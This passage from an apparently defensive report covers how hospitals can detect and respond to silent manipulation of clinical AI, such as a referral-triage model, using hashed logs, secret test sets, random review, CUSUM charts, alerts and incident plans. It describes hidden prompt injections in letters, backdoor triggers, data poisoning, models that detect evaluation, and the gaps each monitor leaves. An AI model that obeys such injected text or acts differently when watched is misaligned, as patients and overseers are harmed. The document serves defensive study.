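Logging full letters would also create a practical danger, because three years of records would put 438,000 letters in a second place that security staff and suppliers, as well as clinicians, might be able to open. A fraud model's log pairs the details of each claim with its score, so a fraud ring that stole the log could work out the threshold without submitting any claims.

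The referral system can avoid storing a second copy of the letter by keeping the letter in the patient's record and logging only hashes of the letter and its extracted text. An investigator can later check the letter against its hash, rerun the same extraction software, and check the output against the hash of the extracted text. If both match, the output is exactly what the model read, including any hidden line.

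Nobody can search hashes for a suspicious phrase. Hashes are also no use for a chatbot if the user's words are not stored anywhere else, so the operator has to keep the text itself, preferably encrypted and with two people needed to open it. If a patient has a legal right to have a letter deleted, the hospital can delete it and leave the log entry intact, but then nobody can check what the letter said.

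Ordinary hashes also give short entries little protection. A ten-digit patient number has ten billion possible values, and a modern graphics card can hash them all in seconds to find the match. The hospital should therefore use a keyed hash, which mixes in a secret key, and store the key away from the log. Even then, the record isn't anonymous. If the log shows that a small clinic sent a referral on a certain day and that the system fetched the guidance on breast lumps, a neighbour might be able to guess who the patient is.

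### Protecting the records themselves

An intruder who can change a threshold may also be able to edit the log. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises investigators to look for deleted or altered AI logging as a sign of unauthorised activity. Investigators will find such changes more easily if a separate party holds the log.

Separate custody means that another team controls the record store, so the people who run the referral system can't change or delete its records. S2i2's summary applies the same rule to agents, which should have no write access to logs, so other software has to record what they do. The rule should also cover suppliers, because their staff could have made the change. The hospital should receive a copy of each record as the system creates it, because a copy supplied after an incident is much weaker evidence. Separate custody may also deter insiders. Prompt Risk DB, which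 reproduces MITRE's advice on logging, notes that logs can discourage attackers who want to stay unnoticed.

Hash chaining makes later edits detectable. Each record includes the hash of the one before it, so if someone edits record 118204, its hash no longer matches the one stored in record 118205. An intruder could recalculate every hash from there on, but the final hash would then differ from the copy the hospital sent to its auditor the night before. M-26-14 requires agencies at the Advanced level to hash their logs regularly, though it doesn't specify a chain. Write-once storage also protects against deletion by preventing anything from being erased before a set date. Numbering records consecutively helps staff notice missing ones. If 400 referrals arrived and the log has 396 records, staff need to look for the missing four.

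These measures protect a record only after the software has written it. An intruder who controls that software could log a threshold of 50 while applying 55. A simple consistency check would catch this, because a score of 52 can't produce "routine" at a threshold of 50. A more careful intruder would falsify the score too, so the log should take the score directly from the computer that runs the model and the rating from the booking system that uses it.

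## Monitoring a system's behaviour for signs of manipulation

Good records help an investigator reconstruct a manipulation, but somebody has to suspect one first. Four monitoring methods can raise that suspicion, and an operator can add them one at a time. The first is a reference test set, a fixed set of cases with known correct answers that software runs through the system repeatedly. The next three are expert review of randomly chosen cases, statistical tracking of the system's outputs, and alerts on suspicious inputs or actions. A test set needs only old cases and a little staff time, while alerts are useful only if somebody has time to investigate them.

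The table shows which kinds of manipulation each method can reveal.

| Manipulation | Reference test set | Random expert review | Statistical tracking | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered scan or claim form | No | Faint noise, but not a convincing fake | Only if common, or from one source | Sometimes, such as many near-identical claims |
| Hidden instruction in a letter | No | Yes, if the reviewer reads the original | Only if common, or from one source | Often, if the wording is familiar |
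| False page in the document store | Yes, if test cases use that page | Yes, if the reviewer doesn't rely on the same page | Yes, if it affects many cases | Only if software reports the edit |
| Backdoor | Only if a test case contains the trigger | Yes, if the sample includes a triggered case | Only if the trigger is common | Rarely |
| Changed prompt, threshold or model | Usually | Yes, unless few ratings change | Yes, unless few ratings change | Yes, if software reports the edit |

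Comparing the system with its approved version every hour, as described earlier, is still the quickest way to find an edited prompt or threshold. Monitoring behaviour matters most for manipulations that don't change any files.

### Running the same cases every night

The invented hospital could ask two consultants to rate old referral letters independently, then keep 200 that both rated urgent and 100 that both rated routine. Every night, software would run these letters through the complete system, with the live prompt, guidance and threshold, and compare the results with the consultants' ratings.

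Suppose the system normally rates six of the 200 urgent letters as routine. The letters never change, so this number should barely vary from night to night. If someone makes the system downgrade one urgent referral in six at random, the number will rise to about 38 on the first night.

A set of clear-cut letters would miss the threshold change described earlier, which affected only scores from 50 to 54. The hospital should therefore add a few dozen borderline letters. Consultants will often disagree about these, so the software should compare the system's current rating of each letter with the rating it gave on the day of approval. A few letters containing old, harmless injection attempts are also worth adding, because they show whether a supplier's update has made the system easier to mislead.

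A reference set of any size will miss a backdoor if the trigger isn't in the set. It also can't reveal a hidden instruction in a real letter, and it can reveal drift in incoming letters only if staff regularly add recent ones to the set.

The hospital should keep the test letters secret, because someone who had them could program the system to rate them correctly and rate all other letters however they liked. Secrecy may not be enough with some models. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models can sometimes detect when they are being evaluated. The test letters should therefore describe realistic invented patients and arrive through the normal intake, and only the booking software should be able to identify them, so that it can discard their ratings.

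### Reading a random sample

In random review, a clinician reads a sample of real letters and checks their ratings. This can reveal manipulation however it was introduced, including through a backdoor with an unknown trigger, as long as the sample contains an affected case and the clinician recognises it.

Suppose an attacker has altered a share *p* of all ratings. Each randomly chosen case has a probability of 1 − *p* of being unaltered, so

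**chance of seeing an altered case in *n* reviews = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ**

The manipulation in the running example alters 2% of ratings. The hospital needs 149 reviews for a 95% chance of seeing at least one altered case, which takes eight days at 20 reviews a day. If the attacker alters only 0.1% of ratings, the hospital needs 2,995 reviews, or 150 days. If reviewers recognise only half the altered cases they see, the effective *p* is halved, and the hospital needs 299 reviews at the 2% rate, or 15 days.

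Software outside the referral system should choose the letters, because an attacker who knows which ones a clinician will read can leave those alone.

One wrong rating doesn't reveal a manipulation if the system also makes ordinary mistakes. Suppose 3% of its ratings are normally wrong, and the manipulation raises that to 5%. To have a 95% chance of noticing the rise, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm, the hospital needs about 1,000 reviews, or 50 days. It can detect the manipulation sooner by looking for a pattern in the errors. Three wrong ratings in a fortnight are unremarkable, but if all three concern urgent patients from the same clinic, the hospital should check that clinic's other referrals.

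Targeted review is much faster when the hospital knows where to look. In the earlier example, the manipulated system rated 30 cases a day as routine even though the family doctor had asked for an urgent appointment, and eight of those were altered. A random sample of ten cases from that group has a 95% chance of including an altered one. But this relies on the doctor's request reaching the hospital intact, and an attacker who controls a clinic's letter template might be able to change that field too. A random sample of all referrals doesn't depend on the field.

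Hospitals have carried out reviews on roughly this scale. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in 2024 in which 31 physicians used software to draft 7,545 clinic notes and formally evaluated 356 of them (4.7%). A random sample of that size would almost certainly include an altered note if 2% of all notes were altered, but the chance would be only 30% if 0.1% were.

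### Whether reviewers notice wrong AI output

Reviewers may recognise fewer than the assumed half of altered cases. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms alongside ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

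When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, from 81% to 25% among moderately experienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers. Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers got more than half of these cases wrong.

Text is no easier to check. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, who gave 20 primary care physicians 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained planted errors. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal adequately with the errors. That suggests a physician had at most about a one in three chance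 of fixing a given error. Three quarters of the physicians still considered the drafts safe.

Both experiments were small, and neither involved a real patient. The AI output in them also contained far more errors than a working system's should. People who almost always find the AI correct might check its output even less carefully.

The next table uses these recognition rates to show how many reviews the invented hospital would need for a 95% chance that a reviewer recognises at least one altered case.

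| Altered cases the reviewer recognises | Reviews if 2% are altered | Days at 20 a day | Reviews if 0.1% are altered | Days at 20 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 149 | 8 | 2,995 | 150 |
| 80% | 186 | 10 | 3,744 | 188 |
| 50% | 299 | 15 | 5,990 | 300 |
| 30% | 498 | 25 | 9,985 | 500 |
| 20% | 748 | 38 | 14,978 | 749 |

Hiding the AI's rating until the reviewer has recorded their own is probably the easiest way to move up the table. None of these studies tested this, but it removes the suggestion that misled the radiologists. A doctor who is editing an AI's draft can't work this way, which is one reason everyday use of a system is a poor substitute for a separate review.

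Warnings can help when the reviewer has to see the AI's answer. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three models from different developers. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't show which of the two cues helped, and a hospital that uses such a traffic light also has to protect the three rating models from manipulation.

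A second model, acting as a judge, could also review every rating while clinicians check a sample of its verdicts. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) warns that a judge can also change over time. In its example, clinicians find more and more AI-written notes without follow-up instructions while the judge's scores stay the same. A hospital whose staff had stopped reading the notes would have missed the increase.

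### Tracking the number of urgent ratings

Statistical tracking uses every rating, so it can find small changes that would take weeks to find by sampling, and it needs no expert judgement until there is an alarm.

The invented system normally marks 48 of 400 referrals a day as urgent. If each referral independently has a 12% chance of being marked urgent, the daily number has a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.12 × 0.88), or about 6.5. The manipulation lowers the average to 40, which is 1.2 standard deviations below normal. A single day with 40 would not stand out, because about one ordinary day in eight has 40 or fewer.

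Seven such days in a row are another matter. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the daily shortfalls so that a small but persistent change becomes visible:

**new total = old total + (48 − urgent ratings today) ÷ 6.5 − 0.5, or zero if that is negative**

Subtracting 0.5 each day stops ordinary variation from building up. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that the best allowance is half the shift the operator wants to find, and that 0.5 is a common default for finding a shift of one standard deviation. The chart raises an alarm when the total passes a limit, often 5. The table shows a possible first week of the manipulation.

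| Day | Urgent ratings | Added to the total | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 38 | 1.04 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 41 | 0.58 | 1.88 |
| 4 | 36 | 1.35 | 3.23 |
| 5 | 42 | 0.42 | 3.65 |
| 6 | 39 | 0.88 | 4.54 |
| 7 | 41 | 0.58 | 5.12 |

The chart raises an alarm on day 7, after 56 altered decisions. With these settings, the average delay is seven or eight days, and a false alarm happens about once in two and a half years. A simpler rule, which raises an alarm only when a single day is three standard deviations below normal (28 or fewer urgent ratings), would take more than a month on average.

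*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* proposes using these charts to track how often clinicians disagree with an AI judge. It also cites a precedent involving deliberate harm: work that applied a related test, after the fact, to deaths among the patients of Harold Shipman, a British family doctor who murdered many of them.

The referral hospital can track a similar disagreement by counting how many of the family doctors' urgent requests the system overrules each day. The manipulation raises this number from 22 to 30, a shift of about two standard deviations, so a chart of it would raise an alarm in about four days. The chart should also be less sensitive to a genuine fall in urgent illness, because the doctors would then make fewer urgent requests.

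Real referrals vary more than this arithmetic assumes, with fewer at weekends and more chest complaints in winter. If the true standard deviation is 9, the manipulation is a shift of only 0.9 standard deviations, and a correctly adjusted chart takes about 13 days to detect it. The hospital should calculate the variation from its own past data, compare each day with the same day of the week, and correct for the number of referrals received. It should also keep the baseline fixed, because if software keeps recalculating it from recent weeks, an attacker can lower the urgent share so slowly that the baseline falls with it. If the manipulation began before the baseline period, the chart treats it as normal.

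The chart still can't reliably detect very small manipulations. When 0.2% of referrals are affected, it takes close to a year on average to raise an alarm, and that alarm would be hard to tell from a false one. An attacker can also keep the total constant by marking one routine patient as urgent for each patient the system downgrades. Charts for smaller groups can sometimes show a change that the total hides.

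### One chart for each source

Suppose all eight altered cases come from one large practice that sends 80 referrals a day. Normally 9.6 of these, or 12%, are rated urgent. The manipulation cuts that to 1.6, or 2%. This drop is about 2.75 standard deviations, so a chart for that practice raises an alarm in about three days, compared with a week for the whole-hospital chart.

The hospital doesn't know in advance which clinic to watch. If it runs a chart for each of 150 clinics, and each chart gives a false alarm once every 931 days, staff will have to deal with one about every six days. Charts by age group, diagnosis and ethnicity would add more, and staff may soon assume that every alarm is false.

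Raising the limit from 5 to about 10 brings the false alarms from all 150 charts back to roughly one every two and a half years. The chart for the large practice then takes five days to raise an alarm, giving the attacker two more days and 16 more altered decisions. That delay seems worth accepting for fewer false alarms. A small clinic that sends two referrals a day has an urgent case only about twice a week, so the hospital should chart such clinics monthly or in groups. It should also accept that this method will probably miss a manipulation limited to one small clinic.

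*KAISEN* (2026), a study of how to audit clinical risk models for fairness, measured this trade-off. It simulated a change in each of 48 runs, covering 16 diseases, and applied CUSUM charts with different limits. At the most sensitive setting, the charts detected 41 of the changes and gave 59 false alarms. With the limit doubled, they detected 38 and gave 11 false alarms. All 59 false alarms at the most sensitive setting came from 11 of the 48 runs, so if a chart keeps giving false alarms, a hospital should recheck that chart's baseline before raising the limit on every chart.

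*Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) also reports few false alarms and short delays in tests that simulated falls in a model's accuracy. The tests tracked sensitivity, the share of cancers the model finds. A hospital may not know its model's sensitivity until missed cancers come to light months later, but it can count urgent ratings the same evening.

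### Alerts on inputs and actions

An alert concerns one event, such as a letter that resembles a prompt injection. When malicious documents are rare, most alerts can be false even if the filter is accurate. Suppose one document in 10,000 is malicious, and a filter catches 99% of malicious documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million documents, it would catch 99 of the 100 malicious ones and flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 99 of its 10,098 alerts, or about 1%, would be correct.

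At 400 letters a day, the hypothetical hospital gets about four false alerts a day and one malicious letter every 25 days. Reading four letters takes little time, and the filter is worth having if somebody reads them. A benefits agency that receives 100,000 documents a day would get 1,000 false alerts a day, and checking them at three minutes each would take 50 hours of staff time.

How the software handles a flagged letter matters as much as how accurately it flags them. If it holds every flagged referral until someone has time to review it, it delays about 100 genuine letters, around 12 of them urgent, for each malicious one it stops. With tight permissions, the malicious letter could have caused only one wrong rating, so the filter would do more harm than the attack. Flagged referrals should go straight to a clinician who rates them by hand.

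To make alerts more reliable, an operator should concentrate on reducing false alarms. If about one document in 10,000 is malicious, a filter that catches 80% of malicious documents and wrongly flags one harmless document in 10,000 will be right in 44% of its alerts. Adding a second filter helps less than multiplying the two false-alarm rates would suggest if both filters flag the same harmless phrases. For example, a doctor who writes "please disregard my previous letter" could easily set off both.

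Rules about actions avoid much of this problem because some actions have no innocent explanation. The referral system's account never needs to edit the guidance or open a second patient's record, so a single attempt is enough to justify a phone call. A discharge assistant should also set off an alert if it proposes stopping a blood thinner without opening the test results. For a fraud model, a useful rule flags near-identical claims, which a fraud ring might submit to find the threshold. None of these rules catches a manipulation that stays within the system's permissions, such as a wrong rating.

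Some useful signals come from outside the model. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, suggests watching for clusters of cases in which clinicians overrule the AI, unusual processing times, near-miss reports and calls to the IT help desk. It recommends a scheduled review every week or month, plus an extra one after an incident, an update or a sudden change in performance. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) proposes analysing records of AI use in real time, so that an unexpected pattern of outputs leads to human review before it affects care. The logs it describes can cover several hospitals, which would help with a compromised supplier, because eight odd ratings at one hospital might correspond to 400 across fifty.

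Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) describes an alert for individual scans. Its Ensemble Monitoring Model estimates the uncertainty of a commercial tool's finding of a brain bleed and shows the clinician that estimate. This could expose some altered scans, but a scan that causes the tool to make an error might also cause errors in the models that monitor it.

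### What NIST found about monitoring

There is no accepted standard for this kind of monitoring. Rao and colleagues tried to map the subject in AI 800-4, a report NIST published in March 2026. They held three workshops in April and May 2025, with 33 federal specialists at one, 26 outside specialists at another and 157 people at the third. (The report also gives a total of more than 250, which doesn't match these figures.) They also reviewed 87 papers, and two people sorted the workshop comments into themes. The report is a well-organised collection of expert opinion, but it doesn't measure how common each problem is.

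The report divides monitoring into six categories, each with its own difficulties.

| Category | Question | Difficulties reported |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Setting a baseline, detecting drift, and finding cases with reliable answers |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Logs scattered across many computers |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Little research on how people and AI systems affect each other |
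| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Detecting deceptive behaviour |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | Keeping up with changes in policy |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Measuring benefits to people |

Other problems affect every category. Rao and colleagues heard that trusted guidelines are lacking, that organisations share little information about incidents, and that outsiders can't see enough of a model's workings. Participants also mentioned cost, a shortage of qualified staff and the risk that monitoring invades privacy. They didn't agree on how often to monitor or who should do it.

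The categories do not fully cover silent compromise. The only difficulty listed specifically under security is deceptive behaviour, and the discussion is about models that act differently when someone is watching. Manipulation by an outsider would first show up as a change in functionality. If clinicians monitor functionality and the IT department monitors security, the clinicians may mistake the change for drift while the IT department sees no intrusion. The hospital should send the results of all four methods to one person with the authority to call in both teams.

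### How well hospitals and agencies monitor

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2024 national survey of US hospitals. Among hospitals that used predictive models, 79% said they had evaluated or monitored at least some of them after installation, and 58% said they had done so for all or most. Another 18% answered "don't know". The question combined evaluation with monitoring, so a hospital that checked a model once could answer yes.

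According to Chang and colleagues, IT staff shared responsibility for evaluating models in only 41% of the hospitals surveyed, a lower share than for any other group. Clinicians and managers may be better judges of accuracy than IT staff, but they are less likely to think of tampering.

Suppliers seem to do less monitoring than hospitals. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. The paper describes existing monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive. Stanford HAI says that most radiology AI in use lacks robust performance monitoring. These findings are consistent with the hospital survey, because a hospital can check a product's results occasionally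 without anyone tracking them systematically.

A smaller survey of just over two dozen health system leaders, described in UPMC Enterprises' *Validation and Trust* (2026), suggests that many hospitals would struggle to run a reference test set. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* reports that more than 90% of the health systems had installed AI from outside suppliers, but only 44% had a dedicated platform or environment for testing it.

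The most detailed account of a public body comes from the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, who examined two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, between October 2025 and February 2026. Thousands of health staff used the tools, but the inspector general found "no means to measure their breadth of use for clinical care and documentation", as quoted by TechTarget. A January memorandum from the inspector general's office had already warned that the department's health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI, and so no way to detect patterns (VA OIG, 2026).

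The department hadn't classed either tool as high-impact, and its leaders compared them to search engines. It did class its AI note-taking tool as high-impact, so that tool needed testing and human oversight. VA OIG also found no dedicated way to report safety events involving AI-written documentation. Nothing in the review suggests that anyone manipulated the tools. But if someone had, a doctor who noticed a strange summary would have had no obvious place to report it, and nobody would have been comparing it with other reports.

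*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) argues that relying on complaints and serious incidents alone is unlikely to be enough, and compares regular monitoring to the routine quality checks that hospitals already carry out on imaging equipment. Relying on reports is especially inadequate when a compromise is silent, because patients have no reason to report it.

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework in active use at Stanford Health Care. Each monitoring plan specifies what to measure, when to review it, who must act on a change and what they should do. This addresses a complaint from a participant in the NIST workshops, who found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected" (the next section covers that plan). However, the framework's "system integrity" checks cover uptime, software errors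 and the side effects of other IT changes. A manipulated system that runs smoothly would pass them all, so a hospital that copies the framework should add checks for tampering.

Keyes and colleagues also point to the effort and cost for health systems with limited resources. At the invented hospital, most of the cost would be clinicians' time. At three minutes a letter, the 20 random reviews take an hour a day and the four flagged letters 12 minutes. The 22 urgent requests a day that the system normally overrules take another 66 minutes. (The earlier estimate of half an hour for 30 such cases allowed only a minute each.)

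## Triage, containment and return to service

An alarm shows that a system's behaviour has changed, but not why. A fall in urgent ratings, for example, could come from drift, an ordinary fault, a supplier's update or an attack. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) reports that 95% of 169 incidents covered by the media between 1988 and 2021 involved no attacker. That count mostly reflects visible failures, but it still makes sense to begin with quick tests for ordinary causes, provided staff save the evidence first and protect patients while the tests run.

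### Finding the cause

The invented hospital could run these tests in order, starting with the quickest.

| Test | Result that suggests an ordinary cause | Result that suggests an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Count the incoming letters | Missing or duplicated letters | Many near-identical letters |
| Compare component hashes with the approved list | A mismatch that matches an authorised change nobody recorded | A mismatch nobody can explain |
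| Replay logged letters on the approved version and the one before it | The ratings changed with an update, and the supplier can explain why | The approved version disagrees with the recorded ratings |
| Compare affected with unaffected groups | A slow change wherever doctors use a new letter template | A sudden change at one practice whose letters look the same |
| Inspect the extracted text and retrieved documents | Genuine new guidance | A hidden line, or a page that differs from the official one |
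| Ask the supplier's other customers | The same change on the same date, with a documented reason | The same change, with no explanation from the supplier |

If every hash matches, the cause is probably in the letters, in something missing from the approved list, or in the approved version itself. Someone could also have made a change and reversed it between checks.

A model's answers can vary, so replaying a group of letters gives much better evidence than replaying one. Suppose the log lists ten letters as routine, but the approved version rates each of them urgent 90% of the time. The chance that it would rate all ten routine is one in ten billion (0.1¹⁰), so either something other than the approved version produced those ratings or someone has altered the log. The replay must use the guidance that the system retrieved at the time, because otherwise a later edit could explain the difference.

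If the approved version also rates the letters routine, staff should try the version before it. This helps them tell whether a phrase in a letter is a prompt injection or the trigger of a backdoor. An injection reads like an instruction and will often work on the earlier version too. A trigger can be any phrase, but it works only on a model that someone has poisoned. Goh and colleagues warn that hospitals can mistake a model poisoned before delivery for one under attack in use.

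The timing of a change in ratings can help identify its cause, because drift usually builds up over weeks, whereas an update or an edit takes effect at once. But ratings may also change suddenly when a practice adopts a new letter template. Staff can test whether the template is the cause by copying the text of the new letters into the old template and having the system rate them again.

Investigators may want to use AI tools to read the letters and logs. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) cautions that attackers can target these tools too. A hidden instruction that manipulated the referral system might also manipulate an AI tool that reads it, so the tool should run in isolation and a person should read the key documents.

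Other customers are worth asking directly, since the Health Sector Coordinating Council says vendors do not report some AI compromises. The hospital can send them a few invented letters that reproduce the problem. If they say everything looks normal without testing these letters, that is weak evidence, because their own letters may never contain the trigger.

### When no test is conclusive

Some investigations will still have no answer after the last test. Brennen says it can take weeks to understand why an AI system went wrong. Staff can at least work out how much each clue should change their estimate of the chance of an attack. Suppose they start at 5% and find a clue that is 20 times as likely after an attack as after an innocent fault. The odds of an attack rise from 5:95 to 100:95, which is a chance of about 51%. A second, independent clue of the same strength would raise the chance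 to about 95%.

A hospital can act before it is 95% sure of manipulation. Even a 5% chance justifies rating one practice's letters by hand, because this takes little work. If the cause remains unknown, the hospital should keep rating those letters by hand, review more cases from the affected group and bring in an outside investigator. It should not retrain the model until it knows the cause.

### The health sector's incident guide

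The Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide, published in June 2026, sorts AI incidents into six categories. The examples are for the invented hospital.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Model failure | Ratings get worse after doctors change how they write letters |
| Model compromise | A hidden instruction makes urgent letters routine |
| Data poisoning | Someone adds mislabelled letters to the training data |
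| Privacy breach | The system reveals one patient's details in another's summary |
| Unauthorised action by an agent | The discharge assistant changes a medicine without approval |
| Supply chain compromise | The supplier's underlying model contains a backdoor |

The categories overlap. The guide lists data poisoning both as a form of model compromise and as a separate category, and a poisoned model from a supplier fits three of the six. An unexplained fall in urgent ratings could belong to any of the first three categories or the last. Staff should record a provisional category and start work, because the first steps are nearly the same for all the categories.

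The guide divides the response into four stages.

1. **Triage.** Staff work out which patients and decisions the incident may have affected, when it began, whether anyone needs urgent care, whether the attack is continuing and whether the law requires a report.
2. **Containment.** Staff take the system out of clinical use and switch to the manual procedure. They preserve the weights, settings and logs before they repair anything, and revoke or replace the system's credentials if they suspect a compromise. They then isolate the affected data feeds, call the supplier and check other systems that share components.
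3. **Recovery.** The hospital fixes the root cause, tests the model again and has clinicians decide which patients need follow-up. It also reassesses how risky the system is.
4. **Review.** The hospital examines how long the exposure window lasted, how well containment worked and what to change.

Revoking credentials means cancelling the passwords and keys that let the system open records or save results. This works even if a second copy of the system is running elsewhere. In an abstract for a NIST (2026) workshop, Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argues that containing an agent depends on limiting what it is authorised to do, rather than which part of the network it can reach.

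The guide says staff must also be able to interrupt an agent partway through a task, hold any pending actions for human review and preserve the agent's state for investigators, and must test this at least once a year. Stopping midway can be dangerous. If the discharge assistant replaces a dose by deleting the old entry and then adding a new one, a halt between the two steps leaves the patient with no entry for that medicine. The software should make both changes together or neither, and a clinician should check every record that was open when the agent stopped.

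### Where the published advice conflicts

The Coalition for Secure AI tells staff to make forensic copies before containment. The health guide tells them to remove the system from clinical use first and requires only that they make the copies before repair. For the referral system, the order hardly matters, because the manipulation alters one rating every three hours and copying might take ten minutes. If an agent is changing medication lists, staff should halt it before copying anything, but suspend it rather than shut it down so that its working memory is preserved. The order also matters during cleanup, because the Coalition recommends resetting a compromised chatbot's memory and quarantining suspect documents, and either step could destroy evidence that nobody has copied.

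Sources also disagree about whether to watch an attacker. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), its general guidance for all computer systems, advises organisations to weigh quick recovery against the value of observing the intruder. It describes moving attackers into an isolated copy to watch them, but warns that the delay can be dangerous and says the legal department should discuss the plan first. Brennen lists "surveillance vs. interdiction" among nine topics that a response policy should cover. The health guide's containment steps start by stopping the system. That is the right default when patients are at risk, but a hospital can still learn from the attack by sending copies of incoming letters to an isolated copy of the system whose ratings nobody uses.

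Definitions of an incident also differ. NIST's covers events that threaten a system "without lawful authority" or break its rules. Drift does neither, so a strict reader might not declare an incident until someone had found signs of an attack. Brennen's definition covers any undesirable AI behaviour that could harm people or property, whether or not anyone intended it. It is more useful for silent compromise because a hospital can start responding before it knows the cause.

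NIST may add advice specific to AI, but hasn't settled what it should contain. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a workshop in May 2026, proposes separate projects for attacks on AI and for misuse or malfunction. At the same workshop, Nelson (2026) was still asking which real incidents would justify new guidance, in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*. If NIST does write separate documents for the two categories, both will need the same opening steps, because someone with an unexplained alarm won't know which one to use.

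Some plans also rely on staff understanding the problem before they contain it. The City of San José's *AI Incident Response Plan*, a template for public agencies, has five phases that build on each other, with analysis before containment. An agency that followed this order strictly could leave a manipulated system running for weeks. Brennen's advice avoids this because every AI system must have a short-term containment plan before it goes into use. The plan states what to do with the system while the cause of a problem is unknown.

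The health guide is least helpful on when to switch a system off. It says to ensure that containment "does not impact clinical workflow or patient safety", but the same step calls for removing the system from clinical use. Its template leaves the accuracy threshold for declaring a model failure as "X%". Each hospital has to resolve both problems itself.

### Switching off or leaving on

Suppose the hospital's clinicians have eight hours a day to rate referrals by hand. At three minutes each, they can rate 160 of the 400 letters. If they take them in random order, about 29 of the 240 letters left at the end of the first day will be for urgent patients. The manipulation puts eight urgent patients a day in the wrong queue. An unplanned shutdown could therefore delay more urgent patients than the attack, although those eight might wait weeks if nobody found them.

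The order in which clinicians read the letters changes this completely. In the earlier example, family doctors request an urgent appointment for 70 patients a day, and these include the 48 whom the system normally rates urgent. Reading those 70 letters first takes three and a half hours. With that one rule in the manual procedure, the hospital can switch the system off without leaving any of the 48 until the next day. (A patient whose doctor failed to request an urgent appointment would still have to wait.)

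The hospital can often limit the AI system's use rather than leave it fully on or shut it off. In the table's example, the manipulation affects one practice, which sends 80 referrals a day.

| Measure | Extra clinician time a day | Does it stop the manipulation? |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the system on | None | No |
| Rate the affected practice's letters by hand | 4 hours | Yes, if no other practice is affected |
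| Check every routine rating | 17.6 hours | Yes, if reviewers read the letters and notice the errors |
| Return to the previous version | Little, once tested | Yes, unless that version has the same flaw |
| Read-only mode, in which the system rates letters but nobody uses the ratings | 20 hours | Yes |
| Switch the system off | 20 hours | Yes |

Manual rating for one practice is the best first step because it takes little time and limits the harm while staff check whether the problem is wider. Read-only mode is as disruptive as a shutdown, but it lets investigators compare the system's ratings with the clinicians'. In read-only mode, an agent can open records and draft proposals but can't change anything.

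Each measure also needs an end date. NIST distinguishes emergency workarounds that staff must remove within hours from temporary ones that can last up to two weeks. Without an end date, a hospital could still be running an outdated version, or rating one practice's letters by hand, after staff have forgotten why.

The balance is different for the Universal Credit advances model. Claimants successfully requested about 3,800 advances a day in 2024–25, so having staff review every request would delay money for people who can't wait for their first payment. Paying advances without the model would cost relatively little, since its estimated savings of £4.4 million since May 2022 average roughly £20,000 to £30,000 a week. The department could switch the model off for a week and have staff check a larger random sample of requests, without announcing the change, so that fraud rings don't rush to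 apply.

Someone must have authority to make these decisions at any hour. The health guide names a security director as incident commander and a separate clinical safety lead. Either should be able to order a partial measure alone, since a few hours of unnecessary manual work do little harm. Both should have to approve a restart.

### Rehearsing the manual procedure

The guide requires a documented manual procedure for every AI system in a critical workflow. The procedure must be tested at least once a year, and trained staff must have shown they can carry it out. The guide also tells hospitals to estimate the effect of losing the system for an hour, a day, three days and a week. At the invented hospital, eight hours of clinician time a day would cover the urgent requests, but 1,680 other letters would be waiting after a week.

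People who rely on software can lose the skill it replaces. The guide calls this skill atrophy and notes that it makes the manual procedure steadily worse. The random review described earlier takes little effort and helps prevent this. Clinicians who rate 20 letters a day without seeing the system's answer are practising the manual procedure, and the hospital learns how long each letter takes. If it takes five minutes rather than three, a full shutdown needs 33 hours of clinician time a day instead of 20.

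HealthTech (2026) warns that a 30-day response to a cyberattack can exhaust clinicians as well as IT staff, and that tired people make mistakes. It recommends planning rest rotations and extra staff in advance. Thirty days of rating every referral by hand would take 600 hours at the invented hospital, so the plan should specify whose other work will stop.

### Why restoring a backup may not work

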